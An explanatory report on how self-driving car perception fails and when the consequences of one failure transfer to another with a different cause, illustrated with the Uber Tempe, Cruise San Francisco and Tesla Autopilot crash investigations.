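# When the Consequences of One Perception Failure in a Self-Driving Car Apply to Another with a Different Cause

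## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and how its perception fails

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. It relies on a constantly updated description of which objects are nearby, what they are, where they are and how they are moving. Producing that description is called perception. A *perception error* is a difference between the description and what is really on the road, for instance when the description leaves out a stopped car. Its *underlying cause* can be almost anything. Low sun can wash out a camera image, a programming mistake can drop an object from a list, and a machine-learning model can fail on a vehicle unlike any in its training data. Each of these can remove the same stopped car from the description and lead to the same crash. Investigators, engineers and regulators who have learned what one such failure leads to therefore need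 to work out how far that knowledge applies to a failure with a different cause.

The consequences of a perception failure depend partly on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. With *driver assistance* at Level 2, the car controls its speed and steering, but the human driver must pay full attention throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task, including crash avoidance. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls this an *automated driving system*, and a robotaxi is a familiar example. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, makes the same distinction in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which it uses to collect crash reports from manufacturers and operators. If driver assistance misses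 a stopped car, the driver may still notice it and brake, but nobody on board a robotaxi is responsible for doing so.

### From sensors to brakes

A robotaxi typically carries three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which the software needs to read signs and traffic lights. Lidar scans the scene with laser light and uses the reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. The robotaxi company Waymo (2021) put the range of its lidar at up to 300 metres in any lighting. Radar uses radio waves, which measure speed well and get through rain, fog and dust. Software then combines the data from all three, a step called sensor fusion, so that one sensor can make up for another's weakness. For example, lidar can help show that a stop sign picked up by a camera is only a reflection in a shop window. Waymo (2026) says its sixth-generation system uses lidar and radar as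 backup whenever something limits a camera's view.

In the classic design, the data then pass through a series of steps. Detection locates objects, classification gives each one a type, such as pedestrian or truck, and tracking links detections over time to estimate speed and direction. The software uses these results to predict where each object will go, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. An error in one step can cause errors in later ones. For example, if the software uses an object's type to predict its movement, a wrong type can produce a wrong forecast even when the position is exact. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) explains that the planner cannot correct perception errors because it has to treat perception's description of the road as true, with no other source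 to check it against. A planner that works as designed will therefore drive into a stopped car that the description omits.

Newer systems separate these steps less clearly. Waymo once ran separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the move to fewer, larger ones. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, with "end-to-end" neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo objects that people cannot easily understand how such a network reaches a decision. Its own design, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), still represents objects explicitly and has a separate layer that checks the paths the driving model proposes. It also passes later stages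 "rich embeddings", long strings of numbers that summarise the scene but that people cannot read directly.

These design choices affect how well engineers can compare two failures. If the system produces an explicit list of objects, they can establish whether both failures caused the same error in it. A purely end-to-end network may have no such list. In a mixed design, two failures could produce the same list but different accompanying numbers, so the planner might respond differently to what looks like the same mistake.

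### The forms of a perception error

Engineers usually sort perception failures either by form or by cause. Sorting by form only requires comparing the software's description with the real road. In a *missed detection*, the software fails to report an object that is there. Molloy and McDermid show a pedestrian crossing where the software detected some people and missed others, one of them half hidden behind another pedestrian and two behind trees. In a *false detection*, the software reports an object that does not exist, as when a Tesla's display showed a truck crossing ahead where there was only cloud. In a *misclassification*, the software reports a real object as the wrong type, as when a Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light.

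The software can detect an object and classify it correctly but get its *position or speed* wrong. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left. If the software has the wrong position or speed for an oncoming vehicle, the turn can become dangerous even though the vehicle was detected. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that analysts can count a large position error as both a missed detection and a false detection, because the object is missing from its true place and reported somewhere else. In a *late detection*, the report is correct but delayed. If a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van and the software detects the cyclist half a second later than it could have, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers another 7 metres before it begins to brake.

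How these errors affect driving depends largely on whether they make the road look safer or more dangerous than it is. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates the time between failures of autonomous vehicles, groups missed detections with the speed and distance errors that make a dangerous scene look safe, because both can leave a car failing to brake. It groups false detections with the errors that make a safe scene look dangerous, because both can cause needless braking. Salay and colleagues point out that distance also matters, because missing a vehicle may be hazardous if it is close but harmless if it is far away.

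Time matters too. Perception software reports many times a second, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, observe that a car can compensate for one missed report by braking harder afterwards, but a miss that persists as the car nears an obstacle may become impossible to correct. Detections can also flicker, as in one scenario in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) where the software repeatedly loses and re-detects a pedestrian crossing the road. Failures are therefore better compared by *misperception pattern* than by single error. A misperception pattern is a sequence of errors over time that analysts describe by its form alone, such as no report of the car ahead during the last three seconds of the approach.

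### Something broke, or nothing did

The first step in sorting failures by cause is to ask whether anything in the car has malfunctioned. If it has, the relevant international standard is ISO 26262, which calls the cause a *fault*. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause a failure", in hardware or software. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the three usual categories, which differ in how long the fault lasts. A permanent fault, such as a processor damaged by overheating, stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a loose lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. A transient fault is temporary and hard to reproduce, such as when electromagnetic interference flips a single bit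 in the sensor data.

Perception can also go wrong in a car with no fault, because sensors and machine-learning models have limits. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers such cases in a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines the cause as a *functional insufficiency*, a shortfall in what the designers specified or in how well the system performs. The insufficiency takes effect when a *triggering condition* on the road exposes it. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in particular lighting. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.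 Neural networks have insufficiencies of their own. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, trace missed objects to networks that perform poorly in conditions absent from their training, and late braking to networks that need more computing than the car can supply in time.

ISO treats functional insufficiencies separately from systematic faults because the measures against them differ, though it allows that the former could be interpreted as the latter. This division is sensible for deciding what to repair, but much less informative about what happens on the road afterwards. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed one event, a hands-off driving feature that switches on where it should not, under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under ISO 26262, they placed the function outside the safety-critical grades, while under ISO 21448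 they concluded that the remaining risk needed further assessment. Yet they gave the same ratings in both analyses for how badly people could be hurt and how easily the driver could regain control. The agreement is modest evidence because one team made both judgments, but it is what one would expect when both analyses rate the same event.

Different kinds of cause can also produce the same form of error. Nascimento and colleagues list poor generalisation in a machine-learning model, degraded input and timing mismatches between components as possible causes of missed detections. A camera that heat or a knock has shifted out of alignment can produce wrong positions, and an overloaded processor or a slow data link can delay detections. An analyst who knows only that the software missed a car cannot tell whether ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 covers the cause.

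### From cause to harm

An underlying cause can lead to a perception error, then to *hazardous behaviour*, then to harm. Hazardous behaviour is anything the car does because of the error that can hurt someone, such as failing to brake. The sequence can stop at any point. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that failing to brake causes harm only if something is in the way, and that even then the vehicle in front may speed up or change lanes, or a supervising driver may step in.

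This makes it possible to separate how often an error happens from what follows when it does. For a traffic situation S and an error pattern E,

P(S, E and harm) = P(S) × P(E | S) × P(harm | E, S)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first term is *exposure*, how often the car is in that situation. The second is how often the software makes the error there, and the third is how often harm results once it has. Salay and colleagues build a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, on a factoring of this kind.

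An invented example shows why it is useful to separate how often the software misses an object from how often a miss ends in a crash. Suppose glare makes the software miss a stopped car on one approach in 10,000, a software flaw does so on one approach in a million, and half of the misses from each cause end in a crash. Glare then produces one crash per 20,000 approaches and the flaw one per 2 million. The miss rates differ a hundredfold, and knowing one doesn't help estimate the other, but the one-half chance of a crash after a miss might apply to both causes.

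### The transfer condition

Whether it does serve for both depends on the *transfer condition*: given the same perception error in the same traffic situation, the outcome does not depend on the underlying cause. In symbols,

P(harm | error, situation, cause) = P(harm | error, situation)

The right-hand side is the probability of harm given the error and the situation. The left-hand side is the probability of harm given the cause as well, and the equals sign means that also knowing the cause doesn't change the probability.

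A robotaxi approaching a stopped car at 60 km/h on a dry, straight road could miss it for different reasons. Low sun might wash out the camera image while the other sensors fail to make up for it, so the software never detects the car. Or the sun might be behind the robotaxi and every sensor might work, but a flaw in the tracking software deletes the car from its list of objects. In both cases the planner receives data showing an empty lane, so the robotaxi does not brake and hits the stopped car at 60 km/h. The injuries depend on the speed, the two vehicles and the people in them, so an investigator who has studied the glare crash already knows most of what there is to know about the consequences of the tracking flaw.

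The consequences of one perception failure cannot be assumed to apply to another if the cause of either also affects the outcome in some other way. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate circumstances that influence whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm, such as road friction, from those that affect only the sensor's input, such as the colour of an obstacle. An odd paint colour may hide a car from a camera without lengthening anyone's stopping distance, whereas rain may delay detection and also reduce the tyres' grip during braking. Salay and colleagues warn that poor visibility from rain or snow is more likely where friction is low, so analysts cannot treat the two as independent. Analysts can account for this by treating friction as part of the situation and comparing a late detection caused by rain with one caused by a software flaw on an equally wet road.

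A cause can also change how long the error lasts. In Salay and colleagues' left-turn example, rain disturbs each report of the oncoming car's position independently, whereas a car body that poorly reflects the sensor's signal spoils every report. Glare may end when the road bends, while a deleted object may stay deleted. Two failures that look identical at one instant can therefore be different misperception patterns, in which case the transfer condition does not guarantee that the consequences of one apply to the other.

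With driver assistance, the cause of a perception failure can also affect the supervising driver. Low sun that washes out the camera image may also dazzle the driver, so a missed car might lead to a crash. If a software flaw caused the same miss, the driver's view would be unaffected and they might brake in time. Analysts can add the driver's view to the description of the situation, as with friction. Each addition makes the condition more plausible but leaves fewer past crashes that match.

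Dividing serious crashes by cause would leave many causes with one crash or none, because there are few such crashes to begin with. Salay and colleagues note that perception software under development for safe use will not produce the hazardous patterns on most drives, which makes direct evidence hard to collect. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, and in 2025 it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. Even if a cause led to no serious crashes in 200 million miles, its true rate could be as high as one in about 67 million miles, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

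Crashes and near misses caused by glare, software flaws and unfamiliar objects can all be used to estimate the consequences of missing a stopped car if the transfer condition holds. Otherwise, pooling them gives a wrong estimate of the danger. For example, an estimate based on late detections in dry-weather glare would be too low for late detections in heavy rain.

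## Two crashes in which a person was sensed but misunderstood: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Investigators have published unusually full records of two crashes in which an automated driving system hit a pedestrian its sensors had picked up. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and dragged her along the street. Neither investigation found a failed sensor or computer, so in ISO's terms both crashes came from functional insufficiencies. An analyst who sorts failures by form might also call both misclassifications, because in each case the software detected something where the person was but did not reliably identify it as a person. The consequences of one crash therefore seem likely to apply to the other.

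### Tempe: a label that kept changing

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of the Tempe crash. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and a driving system still under development. Shortly before 10 p.m. it was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The road was dry and the street lights were on. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

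Uber's software labelled every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The label usually came with a goal, an assumption about where the object was heading. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, a record of its earlier positions, to predict a path. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, because Uber had not designed the system to expect jaywalking. The software could still project a path from the person's measured speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

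Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. A single position shows where something is but not how fast or in which direction it is moving. After each change, the software therefore had to start again as though the woman had only just appeared. The car's data show how often this happened:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
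|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
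| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision predicted |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision predicted |

None of these labels was "pedestrian". Even when a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a little history, the prediction was wrong, because the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would follow that lane, and the woman was crossing it. At 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the car's own lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact the plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

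It then took no action for one second, by design. Uber called this *action suppression*. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a rate called *jerk*). During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert them that the delay had begun. Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

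After the delay, the car would brake as hard as those limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

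The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because the jerk limit also made the braking build up slowly. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if it had begun braking at once within its own limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

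### What would have prevented the Tempe crash

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the newer version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which Uber said would have prevented the crash. This is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information, but weaker evidence about which part of the software mattered most, because the rerun tested several changes together. By then Uber had, among other changes, given pedestrians a possible goal of crossing mid-block, started keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed action suppression.

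The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have handled 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The NTSB reports that the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. But the simulated brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before impact, barely earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear, so even a very late recognition can be survivable if the car brakes in the time that remains.

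The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. NTSB found that she had a clear line of sight to the woman throughout and that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see her and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Nothing that confused the software in Tempe made the woman harder for a person to see, whereas low sun can hamper both the camera and the driver. With an attentive operator, the same perception error would probably not have led to a collision.

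The Tempe misclassification affected the driving in almost the same way as a late detection. The planner had no predicted collision to act on until 1.2 seconds before impact. If the sensors had first detected the woman at that moment, the software would have gone through the same one-second delay, alert and gentle slowdown. The one visible difference is the plan to steer around her, which the car abandoned within 0.3 seconds. An engineer could reasonably use Tempe to estimate the consequences of a late detection caused by, say, fog on a lidar cover, provided the speed, the braking rules and the operator's attention were similar. The repair would be quite different, because a better sensor would have done little for a car that already had the data.

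### San Francisco: a frontal impact judged to be a side impact

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned into the San Francisco crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes, although Cruise redacted much of Exponent's detail. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines into one and drew engineering lessons that were outside the investigators' remit.

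At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars started across the intersection. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would leave the lane in time. She did, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

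Up to this point the robotaxi's perception was better than the Uber car's. It had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds and correctly labelled her a pedestrian, and it was also tracking the Nissan. The paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's route but did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver then fled.

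The robotaxi's tracking of the woman became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. She landed 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It was also detecting "occupied space" ahead, an area with something unidentified in it, and this made it brake and steer. It sent those commands 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her.

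Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had requested braking the moment she landed in its lane, but also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, about two seconds earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, since reacting to the Nissan's collision would have given the robotaxi more time to stop. Exponent's view that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people typically take one to three seconds to respond to a hazard. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, accepts that some delay may be unavoidable in a real system but argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

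The robotaxi braked hard after the impact, running over the woman with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. Its collision software then determined whether the car would stay put or pull over, based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. Cruise had programmed the software to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that covers pedestrians, so the unidentified object got the same treatment as a correctly labelled pedestrian. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent labelling did not contribute to what the car did next.

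The software misjudged where the woman was. It relied on tracking data from just before impact, when the car's own bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors and only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

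A mapping error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the side-impact error.

The car started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, before receiving an answer to its request for guidance from Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them without labelling or tracking them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software interpreted as a loss of driving capability. Koopman points out that the car might otherwise have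 dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

The woman survived with severe injuries. They came from the Nissan, the robotaxi's first impact and the dragging, so they cannot be attributed to a single perception error.

### The recall and the estimate of how often it might recur

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. On 2 November it recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still, which could happen after the car hit someone already down on the road ahead of it. The company said that its updated software would have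 kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official recall form that followed, lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". The recall therefore identifies the hazardous behaviour and when it could occur, but not why the software got the woman's position wrong.

Cruise estimated, from past driving data and simulations, that this defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The range is wide because there was little evidence. Quinn Emanuel put Cruise's total driving at just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance was about 39 per cent if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, and about 5 per cent if it was one in 100 million. One crash cannot rule out either rate, though it fits the higher one better. Even the lower rate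 matters for a large fleet. Waymo had driven 200 million miles by August 2026, and a fleet with the same defect would have had 2 to 20 such crashes on average over that distance in similar traffic.

The estimate combines how often a pedestrian ends up on the ground in front of the car with how often the software responds wrongly. It cannot be applied to a car on quiet suburban roads, where the first of these rates would be different, and it doesn't measure how badly people would be hurt. NHTSA had opened its own investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case, reports five collisions with pedestrians in the data NHTSA had analysed, three of which caused injury. By then Cruise had shut down and none of its systems were on the road.

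### What an engineer who knew only Tempe could have predicted

An engineer who had studied only the Tempe crash could have predicted much about the robotaxi's first impact. In both cars, the software forecast the person's movements on assumptions that left out what happened. Uber had not allowed for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, and Cruise had not allowed for another vehicle throwing a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. Both systems then lost the continuous record of the pedestrian's movements that they needed to correct the forecast, and reacted too late to slow down much. The engineer would have known that these failures could lead to an impact at close to full speed.

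The engineer could also have suggested a useful precaution. After Tempe, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. Koopman similarly recommended to Cruise that its software allow for people who may still be nearby after it loses track of them. Some Cruise staff described the October crash as an "insane hypothetical", but Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a vehicle could throw a pedestrian into another lane. The Tempe record would not have revealed that scenario, but it did show what can happen when software discards a person's tracking history.

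Estimating the injuries from the first impact would have been harder. The Uber car was travelling at 39 mph and the robotaxi at 18.6 mph, so the Uber car had more than four times the kinetic energy per kilogram. The engineer could have used Tempe to estimate how late the robotaxi would react, but would have needed evidence from slower impacts to estimate how badly the woman would be hurt.

The engineer would have known from the Tempe record that a person could end up beneath the car. The collision pushed the woman under the Uber car, which carried her along, and she came to rest 75 feet (23 metres) from the point of impact. But the car was still moving at close to 40 mph when it hit her, and the operator had only just begun to react, so the natural lesson was to brake sooner and harder. Nothing in the record suggested that a stopped car might set off again with someone underneath it. Uber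 relied on a human to take over in an emergency, whereas Cruise had to program what its car would do on its own after a crash, and that program caused the additional harm.

The obvious improvement to Uber's software, treating every unidentified object as a possible person, would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco either. Uber's system treated such objects as stationary and mostly ignored them. Cruise's system treated them as possible people, so the robotaxi braked for something it had not identified, which Koopman counts among the things that went right. The dragging still happened because the software's mistake at that stage was about where the woman was.

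Cruise's early reports on the San Francisco crash would have made it look more like the Tempe crash than it was. Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA after one day and again after ten days, and Koopman notes that both reports left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Anyone comparing the crashes from those reports would have seen two pedestrians hit by cars that reacted too late.

### What "misclassification" reveals about the consequences

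Knowing that a failure was a misclassification helps engineers decide where to look for a repair. The sensors must have returned some information about the object, so the weakness is probably in how the software interpreted it. Uber's rerun supports this, because newer software identified the woman from the same data.

Misclassification is a much less useful category for predicting harm, because a wrong type matters only if the software uses the type to decide something. Suppose a car labels a pedestrian as a bicycle throughout its approach but keeps her tracking history and predicts from it that she will cross the road. It may brake in time, and the mistake will then have done no harm. In Tempe, the same wrong label led the software to assume a false goal for the pedestrian, and each change of label erased her tracking history, with fatal results. In San Francisco, the type made no difference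 to the decision to pull over. Strictly speaking, the dragging followed from a position error that led the software to misjudge the collision, and calling the whole crash a misclassification hides this.

The consequences of a crash also depend on what the car does after the first impact. Harm can be divided accordingly:

total harm = harm from the first impact + harm from what the car does next

The transfer condition can hold for the first impact and fail for what happens afterwards. Two cars that recognise a pedestrian equally late, at the same speed and with the same braking rules, should cause similar first impacts, but the total harm may be very different if one then stays stopped and the other pulls over. To predict the whole outcome, engineers therefore need a misperception pattern that continues past the moment of impact and includes the reported position as well as the type.

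When those details match, the cause matters much less. If a dirty lidar or a timing fault had made Cruise's software place the woman beside the car, the same rule would have made the car pull over and drag her. The San Francisco crash is good evidence about the consequences of any failure that causes the same software to classify a frontal impact as a side impact, and the Tempe crash is good evidence about those of failures that delay the recognition of a person until the last second or so.

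## Tesla crashes with the same missed vehicle and different causes

Millions of Tesla owners have cars that can steer and brake under supervision, so investigators can compare more similar crashes than they could with Uber's test cars or Cruise's robotaxis. Two drivers died in Florida, one in 2016 and one in 2019, when their Teslas drove without slowing down into the sides of truck trailers crossing the road. Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which a newer Tesla system was driving in sun glare, fog or dust.

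### Two crossing trucks

In both Florida crashes, the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for adaptive cruise control combined with automatic lane-keeping. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, a truck coming the other way turned left across the path of a Model S. Shortly before dawn on 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, a truck moving at about 11 mph pulled out of a farm driveway in front of a Model 3. The facts below come from two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) on Williston and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* on Delray Beach.

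| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Light and weather | Clear afternoon, sun high and behind the car | Clear, about half an hour before sunrise, no street lights |
| Speed (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Collision warning or automatic braking | None | None |
| Time without hands on the wheel before the first alert | 1 to 5 minutes | About 25 seconds |
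| Result | Car went under the trailer and lost its roof; driver died | Car went under the trailer and lost its roof; driver died |

The two cars had different sensors and vision software. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, the Model S had a single 1-megapixel monochrome camera, linked to a Mobileye vision processor, and a Bosch radar with a range of 525 feet (160 metres). At 74 mph the car would cover that distance in just under five seconds. The Model 3 had eight cameras as well as radar, and by then Tesla had replaced Mobileye's vision software with its own.

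Tesla also gave different explanations for the two crashes. After Williston, it said that Autopilot had failed to detect the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The Delray Beach crash happened before dawn, so a bright sky could not have caused that miss. Tesla told the NTSB that its vision software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the camera's detections had never matched the radar's.

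However, the causes overlapped. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the Model 3's collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. When NHTSA closed its own Williston inquiry, it noted that industry research had validated emergency braking for rear-end collisions. So even perfect detection might not have triggered emergency braking in either car. The two crashes are good evidence that different sensors and software can lead to the same hazardous behaviour, but weaker evidence that wholly unrelated causes can.

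The injuries depended on the shape of what the cars hit. The underside of the Delray Beach trailer was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) off the ground, high enough for the car's bonnet to pass beneath it, so the roof and windscreen pillars took the impact instead of the front structure. At Williston the car lost so little speed under the trailer that the airbags did not deploy until it hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later. An engineer who knew what had happened to the Williston driver could have predicted the Delray Beach injuries closely without knowing why either car failed to detect the truck. The same prediction would be wrong for a car that failed to detect a stationary hatchback, because its front structure and airbags would absorb much of the impact.

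### What the first crash predicted about the second

What the car did at Williston was a better guide to later crashes than the bright sky. It suggested that on a road with cross traffic, Autopilot might hold its set speed into a crossing truck, and that a driver who had come to rely on it might not step in. Both happened at Delray Beach. Someone who took the bright sky to be the lesson of Williston would have expected the Delray Beach car to avoid a repeat, because it had more cameras and newer software and was driving before dawn.

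The NTSB had drawn much the same conclusion in 2017. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether the driver was paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had built in those restrictions. All three measures would work regardless of why the software missed a truck.

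The other five manufacturers told the NTSB what they were doing or planned to do. Tesla had not officially responded by January 2020, though it had shortened the time before an alert and added a lockout for drivers who set off too many. These changes could not have helped in Delray Beach, where the driver switched on lane-keeping 9.9 seconds before impact and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. The first alert was not due for about 25 seconds.

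Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have made more difference. The Delray Beach highway had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, and Tesla's manual said that Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. But the software let drivers use it wherever it could detect adequate lane markings. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is safe to use them. That argument depends on an attentive driver, but the NTSB had found that people are poor at monitoring automation. NHTSA declined to develop the verification method, saying it would act if it found a defect trend. The NTSB later named NHTSA's failure to develop the method as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash.

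### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla system that also drives on city streets. Despite its name, the version sold to customers is driver assistance. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the camera images and alert the driver. NHTSA calls this the *degradation detection system*.

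NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 after four crash reports. In one of those crashes, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 NHTSA raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says this step means the regulator has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is studying six more incidents that may be related.

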